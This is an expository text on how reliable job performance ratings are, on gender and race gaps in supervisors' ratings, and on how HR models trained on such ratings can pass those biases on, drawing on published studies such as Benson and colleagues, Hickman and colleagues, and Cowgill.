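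Applying several corrections to a correlation can produce implausible results. Foster and colleagues cite an analysis in which corrections raised the average correlation between mental ability and job performance from 0.23 to as much as 0.88 for some jobs. If that were right, a single test would account for more than three quarters of the variance in performance.

### Error or a different view of the job

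The attenuation formula treats all disagreement between two raters as error. Jackson and colleagues' study of supervisors describes a dispute over this that goes back to 2000. Schmidt and colleagues held that interrater reliability is the only right basis for the correction, because differences between raters come from leniency, halo, mood and chance. Murphy and DeShon saw no clear justification for treating all the differences as error. One supervisor may know an employee from client meetings and another from the warehouse, and the employee may actually perform better in one place than in the other.

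Some evidence favours the second view. In fields such as healthcare and workplace safety, two raters often watch the same person at the same time. Burke and colleagues, cited by Jackson and colleagues, give a provisional reliability of about 0.80 for such ratings. This suggests that supervisors usually disagree partly because they see different things, though raters in those fields may also have clearer standards.

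Hoffman and colleagues also found that people closer together in the hierarchy saw the same manager more alike, which would be odd if differences in ratings were pure error. After correction for noise, the shared opinions of bosses and peers correlated at 0.86, those of peers and subordinates at 0.69, and those of bosses and subordinates at 0.55. Being close may give people similar information or similar interests, and the correlations can't separate the two.

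Jackson and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the rater effects is legitimate. They used a figure from assessment centres, where trained observers rate candidates in several exercises, such as a role play or a group discussion. In two earlier studies, 34 to 38 percent of the variance in those ratings came from observers noticing that people did better in some exercises than in others. Jackson and colleagues assumed that the same share of supervisors' rater effects was valid. Under that assumption, the reliability of overall ratings rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one sample, and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other.

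This calculation depends on the assumption being right. Assessment centres use deliberately different exercises, and their observers have little to do but observe, so the share could be quite different in an ordinary workplace. Jackson and colleagues propose measuring the share directly with an experiment in which every rater would assess the same employees in every setting. Differences between settings would count as performance, and differences between raters in the same setting would count as error.

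The dispute matters less for hiring than for feedback or pay. Even a legitimate difference between supervisors is hard to predict from a résumé, and when the retail chain scores an applicant, it may not know which supervisor the applicant will get.

### Whether selection tests are better than they look

The correlation between a single selection test and performance ratings, known as the test's validity coefficient, is rarely above 0.20. A test with a coefficient of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in ratings. But applicants usually take the test before they have met their future supervisor, so it can't predict that supervisor's quirks. Foster and colleagues therefore want to compare the 4 percent with the share of the variance that is due to the person rated, which they put at about 25 percent. By that measure, the test accounts for 16 percent of the variance it could predict.

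They did the same for four common methods combined: a structured interview, a mental ability test, a personality questionnaire and a test of emotional intelligence. Using correlations from published research, they estimated that the four together account for 16.4 percent of the variance in ratings, which is 66 percent of the 25 percent. Foster and colleagues conclude that selection methods have for years predicted most of what they can predict.

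Ozkum, in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?* (2024), objects that the division works only if the tests predict nothing except the ratee's part of the rating. Ozkum simulated 1,000 workers using Foster and colleagues' correlations and a 2020 estimate by Jackson and colleagues that the ratee's part is just under 30 percent of the variance. By Foster and colleagues' method, the tests should have predicted about 56 percent of that part, but when Ozkum checked directly, they predicted 9.8 percent. Because the data were simulated, the result can't show how tests relate to rater effects in practice, but it does show how much the 66 percent depends on an assumption that Foster and colleagues did not test.

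A commentary titled *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* describes the proposal as squaring the correlation and multiplying by four. Multiplying by four is the same as dividing by 0.25, so the proposal is equivalent to correcting the explained variance for attenuation with an assumed rating reliability of 0.25. With the published reliability estimates for supervisors, the 66 percent falls to 36 percent at a reliability of 0.45 and to 25 percent at 0.65.

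Foster and colleagues took their 25 percent largely from studies that combined raters in different roles, so it is a poor match for ratings by supervisors alone. But they have one good reason to prefer a low figure. If supervisors share a bias against some group, they will agree more, and the analysis will count their bias as performance. *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* (2024), another commentary, similarly warns that statistics on rater error can indicate the quality of ratings but can't guarantee it.

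The tests may therefore predict supervisors' shared opinion better than the raw correlations suggest. This doesn't establish how well they predict true performance, because two supervisors who agree that a quiet store manager lacks ambition could both be wrong.

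## Whether ratings are biased against groups of workers

Supervisors who share a prejudice will agree with one another, so researchers need evidence other than agreement between raters to tell whether supervisors underrate women or ethnic minorities.

### Gap and bias

The group gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. If men's ratings at the retail chain average 2.9, women's average 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the group gap is 0.25 in favour of men. Anyone who has the file can calculate it. The gap matters whatever its cause, because a chain that promotes its highest-rated staff will promote a smaller share of women than of men, which can become a legal problem if the difference is large.

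Bias is a further claim, that supervisors give one group lower ratings for equal true performance. In large groups random errors cancel out, so

gap in ratings = gap in true performance + gap caused by raters

The file contains only the left-hand side of the equation. The 0.25 gap could come from biased supervisors judging equally good managers, or from accurate supervisors and a real difference in performance. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out bias either. If the women did better work than the men but got the same ratings, supervisors underrated them.

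A real difference in performance may also exist only among the people the chain hired. If the chain held women to a higher standard when hiring, the women on its staff would outperform the men even if women and men in general were equally good at the job.

Since nobody has a record of true performance, researchers have tried four ways around the problem.

- They compare ratings with objective records, such as sales or absences, for the same workers. This works only if both groups had the same chance to build up a good record.
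- They have supervisors from different groups rate the same workers. If black and white supervisors disagree about the same black employees, the supervisor's race probably matters, but the comparison can't show which supervisors are right.
- They follow people with equal ratings to see how they do later. If women with a 3 go on to outperform men with a 3, the women's ratings were probably too low, provided the later measure is fair.
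- They run experiments in which people judge identical work under a man's or a woman's name. Any average difference must come from the name, though a volunteer reading a stranger's file may not judge as a supervisor would after a year of working with someone.

### Two ratings of the same employees

Benson, Li and Shue (2025) studied how one large retail chain rated men and women in the United States, using data on 29,809 management-track employees between 2011 and 2015. The final figures are in their *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025).

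The company used a "Nine Box" grid, on which a supervisor gives each subordinate two ratings from 1 to 3. The performance rating measures past results, such as whether a department met its sales targets. The potential rating is a forecast of what the person could contribute, and companies seldom define it precisely. Shue notes that widely used personnel software, including Workday and SAP, has the grid built in, so many employers probably have both ratings on file. Employees at this company did not see their ratings, but managers with a vacancy could ask HR for a list of people with strong ratings.

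Women's average performance rating was 0.03 points higher than men's, and their average potential rating was 0.08 points lower. These differences are small on a scale from 1 to 3, but they were larger in some parts of the grid. For example, 16 percent of women received the top performance rating and the lowest potential rating, compared with 12 percent of men. Both differences in average ratings remained when Benson and colleagues compared men and women who had the same manager.

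Each year the company promoted 12.6 percent of the men and 11.0 percent of the women. Benson and colleagues estimated how much of this 1.64 percentage point gap came from differences in the ratings men and women received. Ratings of potential accounted for 0.90 points, or 55 percent of the gap. Performance ratings alone would have put women 0.16 points ahead.

Earlier versions gave a wider range. In 2021 Shue put the share due to potential ratings at 30 to 50 percent. The estimate depends on which other factors are adjusted for. In 2022 Shue put it at 53 percent with hardly any adjustment, and at 33 percent after adjusting for performance, age, length of service, race and location.

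Potential ratings had this much influence because they were closely tied to promotion. Among men with the top performance rating, the company each year promoted 8 percent of those with the lowest potential rating and 25 percent of those with the middle one. For women, the figures were 6 and 25 percent.

A promotion algorithm for this company could be trained on either rating, since both are in the same file. A model that reproduced the performance ratings perfectly would score women slightly higher on average, while one that reproduced the potential ratings would score men higher. The direction of the gender gap would depend on which rating the data scientist chose as the target, even though the same supervisors rated the same employees.

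### Whether the potential ratings were too low

The lower potential ratings underestimated women's later performance. Among employees with the same performance and potential ratings, women's performance ratings a year later were 0.033 points higher than men's, but their new potential ratings were still 0.048 points lower.

Much of the later difference follows from the lead that women already had. One year's rating is a noisy guide to the next. An employee one point higher on performance averaged only about 0.38 points higher a year later, and an extra point of potential added about 0.09. Suppose women's average lead in performance, 0.034 points, simply stays the same. Their higher performance ratings predict part of that lead, while their potential ratings, 0.083 points lower, predict a small deficit. Among people with equal ratings, women should therefore be ahead a year later by about

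0.034 − 0.38 × 0.034 + 0.09 × 0.083 = 0.029

This is most of the 0.033 points that Benson and colleagues found. The later ratings mainly show that the women's lead lasted. That still counts against the potential ratings, which were supposed to forecast future contributions but favoured men.

The later measure was also a supervisor's rating. If supervisors inflated women's performance ratings, perhaps to make up for low potential ratings, women would only have seemed to outperform. Shue thinks this unlikely, partly because employees never saw the ratings and because a higher performance rating raised women's chances of promotion about as much as men's.

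Sales records are better evidence. Benson and colleagues had both ratings and sales per hour for 1,062 people, with sales measured against a goal the company set centrally for each location, month and shift. Relative to those goals, women sold about 9 percent more than men. Consistent with this, their performance ratings were 0.10 points higher, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower. These workers are a small part of the sample, so their results can't settle whether ratings are biased for employees whose work has no sales figure.

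Benson and colleagues also report that women outperformed men among people who barely qualified for promotion. The appendix gives estimates of 0.034 points for these women and −0.018 for the men. Each estimate has a margin of error larger than the estimate itself, so this evidence is weaker than the sales comparison.

Women at this company were less likely to leave than men, so the risk of leaving wouldn't justify giving women lower potential ratings. Supervisors may also have been judging potential over a longer period, such as who could run the company in twenty years, and five years of data is too short to test that.

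Benson and colleagues point to stereotyping and an effort to keep staff as reasons for the low ratings. People often associate leadership with qualities they think of as male, such as assertiveness. Shue cites an experiment by Player and colleagues (2019) in which people predicted greater leadership potential for men than for women with identical résumés. CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reports that gender stereotypes also affect how supervisors interpret accounting information about past performance when they judge potential. Danielle Li, one of the economists, told Somers in *Women are less likely than men to be promoted* that stereotypes can influence managers' judgments as soon as they go beyond what they can measure.

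Supervisors' efforts to keep staff could contribute to the gap in potential ratings between men and women in two ways. Men were more likely than women to quit after a teammate got a promotion, and supervisors tended to give higher potential ratings to people they thought might leave. But this accounts for only 12 to 14 percent of the gap. Supervisors also gave higher potential ratings in units where people more often kept the same manager after a promotion, and the gap was somewhat smaller there. This suggests that supervisors hoarded talent, and held on to women in particular because women were less likely to quit in response.

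Potential ratings still contained useful information. Among employees with the same performance rating, those rated high in potential had better performance ratings a year later than those rated low. Shue estimated that if the company ignored both potential ratings and gender, the promotion gap would almost disappear, but the people it promoted would perform worse on average.

### Gender gaps at other employers

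Women are not rated higher than men at every company. Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, studied the 2021 appraisals of 20,199 employees at a wholesale company operating in more than 30 European and Asian countries. Men scored slightly higher on both ratings, by 0.05 for performance and 0.22 for potential. A model trained on either rating would favour men, but only barely if trained on performance.

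Kordsmeyer and colleagues' other results make it hard to call these gaps bias. Neither gap was statistically significant once they allowed for differences between the company's 43 subsidiaries, so the gaps may partly reflect where men and women worked. Ratings predicted promotion about equally well for both groups. The company promoted 4.4 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women in the months after the appraisal, and the ratings explained most of that difference. The researchers had no separate record of how well people worked, so they could not test whether the ratings were accurate.

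At both companies, the gap between men's and women's potential ratings was smaller under female managers, who also rated everybody lower. At the wholesaler, men's average was 0.15 points higher than women's under male managers and 0.09 points higher under female managers. But male and female managers were rating different people, so the figures can't show whether either group of managers was more accurate.

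The gap between men's and women's performance ratings is usually close to zero. Kordsmeyer and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Joshi and colleagues that pooled 93 samples totaling 95,882 people and found an average gap of 0.04.

An employer could instead train a model on past promotions, but promotion rates may differ between groups in ways that performance doesn't explain. Ceccarelli, Herpfer and Ongena found that banks were less likely to promote women than men to senior posts, after accounting for measures of each banker's performance. They found no such difference for promotions to junior posts.

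### Race gaps on ratings and on objective records

Most evidence on race comes from analyses that pool many American studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies with white raters and 14 with black raters. On average, both groups of raters gave higher ratings to workers of their own race. Race made more difference in workplaces than in laboratories, and more where black employees were a small part of the workforce.

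These results suggest that raters favour their own group, but the black and white raters did not necessarily judge the same workers, so the black raters may have rated stronger black employees. To rule that out, researchers would need many workplaces where a black and a white supervisor both rate the same staff. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, could not repeat the 1985 comparison because too few studies had black raters.

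A 2006 analysis was the largest on the subject, with 572 comparisons from 97 studies. White workers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than black workers on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white worker would outscore a randomly chosen black worker in about 58 percent of pairs.

The gap varied with the measure. It was 0.35 for overall performance, 0.13 for helping and similar behaviour, and 0.07 for personality and social skills. In a 1989 army study that McKay and McDaniel describe, white soldiers got higher ratings for technical skill and personal discipline, while black soldiers got higher ratings for military bearing. In six samples with records of dismissals, employers dismissed black workers less often than white workers. A model trained on dismissals could therefore produce a gap in the opposite direction from one trained on overall ratings, as with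 performance and potential at the retailer.

Researchers have long used objective records to test whether supervisors cause the race gap in performance ratings. If they do, the gap should be wider on ratings than on records of output or absence. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found that gaps on objective measures were about as large as those on ratings, and sometimes larger. They concluded that this contradicts the view, held by some in the field, that objective measures show smaller differences.

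*Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) had made a more direct comparison, using 53 samples in which the same workers had both a rating and an objective score. The average racial gap was nearly identical on the two measures. But Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) found a much wider gap on ratings than on objective measures. The table gives the gaps as McKay and McDaniel report them, and all of them favour white workers.

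| Analysis and type of measure | Gap on ratings | Gap on objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, all measures | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Ford and colleagues, output and complaints | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ford and colleagues, training and job knowledge | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, all measures | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Roth and colleagues, quantity of work | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Roth and colleagues, quality of work | 0.20 | 0.24 |
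| Roth and colleagues, absence | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| McKay and McDaniel, all measures | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The close match in the first row comes from averaging two opposite differences. For output and complaints, the gap was wider on ratings than on objective measures, as one would expect if raters were biased. For training and job knowledge, it was wider on the objective measures, which were mostly tests. Tests measure what someone knows, while records of output and complaints measure what they did, so the average combines measures of different things. Some of the other rows rest on very little data. For example, the figures from Roth and colleagues for quantity of work come from three samples with objective measures and five with ratings.

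Random error also affects the comparison, because it shrinks gaps measured in standard deviations and ratings contain more of it than objective records do. When McKay and McDaniel corrected for this, the gap rose to 0.40 on ratings and 0.27 on objective measures. But many of their ratings came from the US government's large set of validation studies for the General Aptitude Test Battery, which had unusually wide gaps. Without those studies, the uncorrected gaps were both 0.21, and the corrected gaps were 0.33 on ratings and 0.27 on objective measures. Whether the gaps look the same depends partly on the correction and on which studies are included.

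### Unequal chances to build up a record

Even an exact match between the two gaps would not prove that supervisors are fair, because employers can give groups unequal chances to do well. For an objective record,

gap in records = gap in true performance + gap caused by unequal opportunity

Suppose true performance differs by 0.10 between two groups. If biased supervisors add 0.15 to the gap in ratings, and worse assignments for the lower-rated group add 0.15 to the gap in sales, both measures will show a gap of 0.25. A researcher who treats sales as true performance will wrongly conclude that the supervisors are unbiased.

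Some studies covered police forces that had assigned black and white officers to areas with different crime rates. An officer in a quiet area has fewer chances to make arrests, however good the officer is. Roth and colleagues left these studies out of their analysis. McKay and McDaniel included them, arguing that unequal opportunity doesn't by itself make a rating biased. They are right, since a supervisor may describe an officer's results accurately, but those results would still be a poor guide to how the officer would do elsewhere.

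Assignments can affect careers in offices too. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution. They found that who led project teams was crucial in explaining why early-career women were less likely to be promoted. A record of projects led would partly reflect whom managers had picked, even though it would look objective.

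Unequal assignments are a less convincing explanation for the widest race gap McKay and McDaniel found, 0.53 on job knowledge tests, since a test doesn't depend on the area someone patrols. They suggest that differences in average cognitive test scores may account for much of the overall pattern, because gaps were generally wider on measures that correlated more strongly with those scores, but they call their explanations largely speculative. They also describe a 1991 study by Waldman and Avolio in which the race gap in ratings mostly disappeared after adjusting for cognitive ability, education and experience. This makes bias a less likely explanation in that sample. But people with equal test scores may not perform equally well, and the adjustment doesn't explain why the scores differ.

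Ratings can also reflect performance better for one group than another, which a comparison of average ratings would not reveal. In *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* (1990), Kraiger and Ford pooled 25 studies and found that ratings were more closely related to objective work performance for black workers than for white workers. A high rating was therefore a better sign of good work for black workers.

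### How the evidence differs by type of rating

The evidence of bias is strongest for ratings of women's potential. Sales records, later ratings and an experiment with identical résumés all suggest that people underestimate women's potential, although the sales records and later ratings come from a single company. The gap at the wholesaler is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. Ordinary performance ratings show little sign of a general gap between men and women, and the largest studies differ on which group is rated slightly higher.

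The race gap in performance ratings is wider and has appeared in many more studies. Raters' tendency to favour their own group suggests that they may cause some of the gap. Comparing ratings with objective records can't show how much, because unequal opportunity may have distorted the records.

The retail chain could check its ratings for gender bias by setting each store a sales goal adjusted for location and season, then comparing the ratings of men and women who did equally well against their goals. This check would be most useful before anyone trained a model on the 2,000 ratings, but it would miss any part of the job not reflected in sales.

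## What a model learns from flawed ratings

A job performance rating contains several kinds of error, and training a model on ratings affects each kind differently. The common criticism of HR algorithms that a model trained on flawed ratings will repeat their flaws ("bias in, bias out") is therefore only partly true.

The retail chain has two problems that *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes. Its recorded outcomes contain errors, and they exist only for people selected by an earlier decision, a problem called selective labels.

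### What a well-fitted model predicts

Suppose a manager's rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = true performance + δ × group + leniency + random error

Here "group" is 1 for members of a group that supervisors may misjudge and 0 for everyone else. The bias, δ, is the number of points supervisors add to that group's ratings, so it is negative if they underrate the group. Leniency is the number of points a particular supervisor adds to everyone's rating.

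The chain's software picks the formula with the smallest squared errors. If three managers have identical résumés and ratings of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, the best single prediction for all three is their average, 3.0. With enough data, a well-fitted model therefore predicts the average rating of people with the same inputs, *x*:

prediction = E[true performance | *x*] + δ × P(group | *x*) + E[leniency | *x*]

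E[… | *x*] means the average among people with inputs *x*, and P(group | *x*) is the proportion of those people who belong to the group.

Random error is missing from the second equation because it averages out. If its standard deviation is 0.2 points for a single rating, it is about 0.02 for the average of 100. In practice few résumés are identical, and a very flexible formula can fit the random error in a small dataset, but more data reduces this problem. More data does not reduce δ, because the average of 10,000 ratings that are each 0.12 too low is also 0.12 too low.

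Leniency doesn't affect the ranking if it is unrelated to the model's inputs, because it then raises everyone's prediction by the same amount. But if a company builds a promotion model that uses each manager's region, and one region's only supervisor rates everyone 0.4 too high, the model will add 0.4 to the score of every manager there. It will keep doing so after that supervisor leaves, until someone retrains it. If the region had five supervisors with equal numbers of staff and only one was lenient, the model would add 0.08. A hiring model has less information about who will supervise an applicant, but a home address or a local college can still indicate which region's supervisors are likely to rate them.

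The equations assume that supervisors rate the whole job. If supervisors overlook part of it, a model trained on their ratings can reward that part only indirectly, through the general factor in job performance.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

Deleting gender or race from the data removes the bias term δ only if the remaining inputs contain no information about group membership.

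Suppose supervisors underrate women by 0.12 points, and the chain's managers have two equally common kinds of résumé. Women wrote 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, perhaps because of different degrees or career breaks. The model has no gender column, so it lowers the predicted rating for every résumé of the first kind by 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 points and for every résumé of the second kind by 0.024 points.

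Women then lose 0.082 points on average and men lose 0.038, a difference of 0.043, or 36 percent of the original bias. In general, the share of the bias that survives equals the share of the variance in group membership that the inputs explain.

The model also changes who bears the bias. A man with the first kind of résumé loses 0.096 points, although no supervisor underrated him, while a woman with the second kind avoids most of the penalty.

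### Why the gap can grow

Predictions vary less than ratings, because nobody can predict everything about a rating from a résumé. A well-fitted model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, which leads to a simple rule:

standard deviation of predictions = correlation between prediction and rating × standard deviation of ratings

Suppose men and women perform equally well, ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 points within each group, and the bias against women is 0.12 points. The group gap in ratings is then 0.12/0.4 = 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation between prediction and rating within each group is 0.4, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.16 points. If the inputs also fully reveal gender, the difference in average predictions is still 0.12 points, and the group gap in predictions is

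0.12/0.16 = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75

The bias is the same number of points in the predicted ratings as in the actual ratings, but it is larger relative to the differences between people because the predicted ratings are closer together. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has a higher actual rating than a randomly chosen woman about 58 percent of the time, and a higher predicted rating about 70 percent of the time.

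A less accurate model widens the gap. With a correlation of 0.2, which is more typical of a single selection test, the gap would be 1.5. Such a model detects few other differences between applicants, so gender accounts for much of the variation in its scores.

The gap grows only if the inputs predict gender well enough. In the example with two kinds of résumé, the remaining difference of 0.043 points would produce a gap of roughly 0.27, slightly less than the 0.3 in the ratings. The two gaps are equal when the inputs explain about 40 percent of the variance in gender, the same figure as the correlation. A real difference in performance grows in the same way, so a wider gap in predictions than in ratings doesn't by itself show that the ratings were biased.

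### An experiment with 9,702 models

In *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023) tested how far a gap in the training data passes into a model. They used data from 2,501 applicants for American jobs in a service industry. Each applicant had filled in a questionnaire about traits such as work ethic and recorded answers to five interview questions. The target was whether the company had passed the applicant to the next stage, not a performance rating.

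The company had passed 60 percent of white applicants, 46 percent of black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants. A common measure of adverse impact divides one group's selection rate by another's, which gives a black–white ratio of 0.77 and a Hispanic–white ratio of 0.62. Hickman and colleagues changed these ratios in the training data, mainly by adding copies of black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, or artificial applicants similar to them. They produced versions of the data with ratios from 0.6 to 1.4, trained 9,702 models and tested each on applicants left out of its training.

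The models' adverse impact rose linearly with the adverse impact in the training data, but with a shallow slope. As the training ratio went from 0.6 to 1.4, the average black–white ratio among the applicants that questionnaire models selected went from 0.69 to 0.84, and the ratio for models that used interview transcripts went from 0.86 to 0.93.

The most accurate model used both kinds of input. It had a black–white ratio of 0.715 when trained on the company's actual decisions, slightly worse than the company's ratio. Training it on data with equal pass rates raised the ratio only to 0.747 and cut accuracy from 70.6 to 69.3 percent.

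The decomposition suggests why this did so little. The models did not have race as an input, so changing the pass rates could affect them only through answers that differed between the groups. Most of the copied applicants had probably given the kinds of answers the company already liked, so the copies mainly repeated what the models had learned from everyone else. If white applicants gave those answers more often, a gap would remain.

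The questionnaire models also widened the gap. When trained on the original decisions, they were right only 57 percent of the time on average, barely better than chance, and their average black–white ratio of 0.69 was worse than the company's 0.77. The transcript models were more accurate and had a ratio of 0.87. The gap in the scores therefore depended a good deal on the type of input, even with the same target.

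### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A developer can require the model to select the groups at more similar rates instead of changing the data. Hickman and colleagues' experiment also appears in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a longer article that examines this method mathematically.

American law generally prevents an employer from using an applicant's race when it calculates a score, so the model has to work from the other inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best compromise between high expected performance and similar selection rates is to rank applicants by

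E[recorded performance | *x*] + λ × P(minority | *x*)

where λ is a bonus that rises as the employer demands more equal rates. They also prove that the bonus must create predictive bias, unless the unadjusted model already met the employer's requirement. Predictive bias means that the same score goes with different average performance in different groups. In this case, the scores would tend to overstate how well minority applicants go on to perform.

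The bonus can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. A minority applicant whose answers resemble those of most white applicants gets only a small bonus, and may lose a place to someone with a larger bonus. In one set of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, more than a fifth of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have chosen lost their places once the required ratio of selection rates reached 0.7. Raising the required ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 also cut the correlation between scores and performance from 0.48 to 0.37. About 90 percent of all 4,320 simulations showed statistically significant predictive bias. Zhang and colleagues also found milder predictive bias in test results from a Fortune 500 company.

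Their proof treats recorded performance as correct. The bonus has the same form as the bias term, δ × P(group | *x*), so if supervisors underrate a minority by 0.12 points, a λ of 0.12 cancels the bias exactly. Anyone who then compared the scores with the ratings would find predictive bias in the minority's favour, even though the scores had become a better guide to true performance. But the chain doesn't know δ, and if supervisors rated everyone fairly, a bonus of 0.12 would itself be a bias.

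### Training on top performers only

Some employers give the software data on only their best employees and use it to find similar applicants. The software can't identify what makes those employees better, because it has no other employees to compare them with.

Suppose 200 of the chain's 2,000 managers have the top rating. Of these, 80 percent once played a team sport and 30 percent did a retail apprenticeship. A program that looks for people similar to the 200 will put more weight on having played a team sport than on the apprenticeship, because more of the 200 played one.

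The full file might show that 80 percent of all 2,000 managers played a team sport, in which case it says nothing about who will do well. If only 10 percent of all the managers did an apprenticeship, former apprentices are three times as likely as the average manager to have the top rating:

P(top | apprenticeship)/P(top) = P(apprenticeship | top)/P(apprenticeship) = 0.30/0.10 = 3

Data on top performers provide only the 0.30. The 0.10 has to come from the rest of the staff.

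The same problem can produce a gender gap even when the ratings are unbiased. If 80 percent of the chain's managers are men and women do the job equally well, about 80 percent of its top performers will be men, and a program that rewards similarity to them will favour men.

MultiCo, the consumer goods company that matched applicants to 40 top performers, ran this risk. The company also had data on applicants, but any difference between them and the 40 could reflect what got people hired, or how a few years at the company had changed them, instead of what made the 40 better than their colleagues.

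### What Amazon's tool was trained on

Published accounts of Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, probably the best-known biased HR algorithm, don't support the claim that it learned from biased performance ratings, though people sometimes cite it as an example of this.

In the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) cited five people familiar with the project, who said a team had worked since 2014 on programs to review résumés. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars. These stars were the tool's output, not its training data, although they resemble performance ratings.

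Accounts differ on what data Amazon used to train its recruiting tool. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the models learned from patterns in CVs that people, mostly men, had submitted over ten years. That would include people Amazon had rejected. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a tool that looked for people like Amazon's existing engineers. The target is unclear in the first account, because submitted CVs don't show which applicants were good. In the second, the tool learned from Amazon's past hiring decisions, or simply from who worked there.

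The case is therefore weak evidence about performance ratings, but better evidence that a model can treat men and women differently without a gender column. Goodman reports that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges. For such a résumé, P(group | *x*) is close to 1, so any bias in the target would pass almost entirely into the score.

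Bias may not have been Amazon's only reason for abandoning its recruiting tool. By 2015 the company knew that the tool treated men and women differently for technical jobs. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters report, adds that the tool was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut it down.

### Many raters in one model

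Supporters of HR algorithms can reply that a model combines the opinions of many supervisors, while an applicant or employee usually depends on the opinion of one. If one of the chain's 50 supervisors gives an extra 0.5 points to graduates of a favourite university, and those graduates are spread evenly among the supervisors, the model adds 0.01 points for that university. Graduates who work for that supervisor get the full 0.5 points, and their colleagues from other universities lose out to them.

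A model can therefore predict the opinion that supervisors share better than it predicts individual ratings. Suppose its predictions correlate 0.40 with individual ratings. Correcting for attenuation with a reliability of 0.45 gives a correlation of 0.60 with the shared opinion, assuming the predictions are unrelated to rater effects. A single supervisor's rating correlates 0.67 with that opinion, so the model would predict it nearly as well as a supervisor who had watched the person work for a year, even if nobody had watched that person. With a more typical correlation of 0.20, the corrected figure would be 0.30. The model would then do much worse than the supervisor, but the alternative at the hiring stage is a recruiter who hasn't watched the applicant work either.

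A model also gives the same résumé the same score every time, which human recruiters do not. In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application* (2023), Koenig reports that algorithms score applicants' free-form answers as accurately and reliably as human judges do, and often improve prediction with little or no adverse impact. However, Koenig worked for a company that sells such assessments, and agreeing with human judges is not the same as accurately predicting later work.

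Pooling removes only errors that differ from one supervisor to another, so it leaves any bias that all 50 share.

### How inconsistent decisions can help

Human inconsistency can also help a model learn something that the people who produced its data did not. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows this with a simple theory of interviews.

A recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One is from a stronger type that is more likely to pass the interview, and the other is from a weaker type that the recruiter prefers for other reasons. The recruiter usually chooses the weaker type but sometimes chooses the stronger one because of mood or some other accident. The model is trained to predict whether a candidate was interviewed and passed, so anyone who wasn't interviewed counts as a failure.

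Let *q* be the fraction of the time the recruiter chooses the stronger type, and suppose that 60 percent of stronger candidates and 30 percent of weaker ones would pass. The model learns a success rate of 0.6*q* for the stronger type and 0.3(1 − *q*) for the weaker type, and always chooses the type with the higher rate.

| How often the recruiter chooses the stronger type | Pass rate of the recruiter's choices | Success rates the model learns (stronger, weaker) | Pass rate of the model's choices |
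|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 0%, 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 36% | 12%, 24% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 24%, 18% | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 45% | 30%, 15% | 60% |

If a biased recruiter is perfectly consistent, the model copies the bias. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model is more biased than the recruiter, because it removes the accidental choices that gave stronger candidates a chance. But those accidental choices also work like a small experiment whose results the recruiter ignores and the model uses, so once the recruiter chooses the stronger type more than a third of the time, the model always chooses it.

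This result depends on an accurate record of who passed. Cowgill also considers interviewers who undervalue the stronger type's successes, and finds that beyond some point the model can only entrench the bias, however inconsistent the recruiter is. In the example, that point comes when interviewers credit the stronger type with less than half of its passes. Performance ratings raise this problem because the supervisor's opinion is the record of success. Cowgill's theory also leaves out random error in the evaluations, and ratings contain a lot of it.

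### A field experiment with software engineers

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested the theory at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict which candidates received a job offer, so the model too learned from human decisions. It used more than a million details of each application, mostly words and phrases from the résumé.

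The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Human screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 candidates anyway. They would have rejected another 30 percent, mostly for a lack of qualifications, but the automatic interviews gave these candidates a chance, and about 37 percent of them passed. This group was 14 percent more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had chosen, and 18 percent more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

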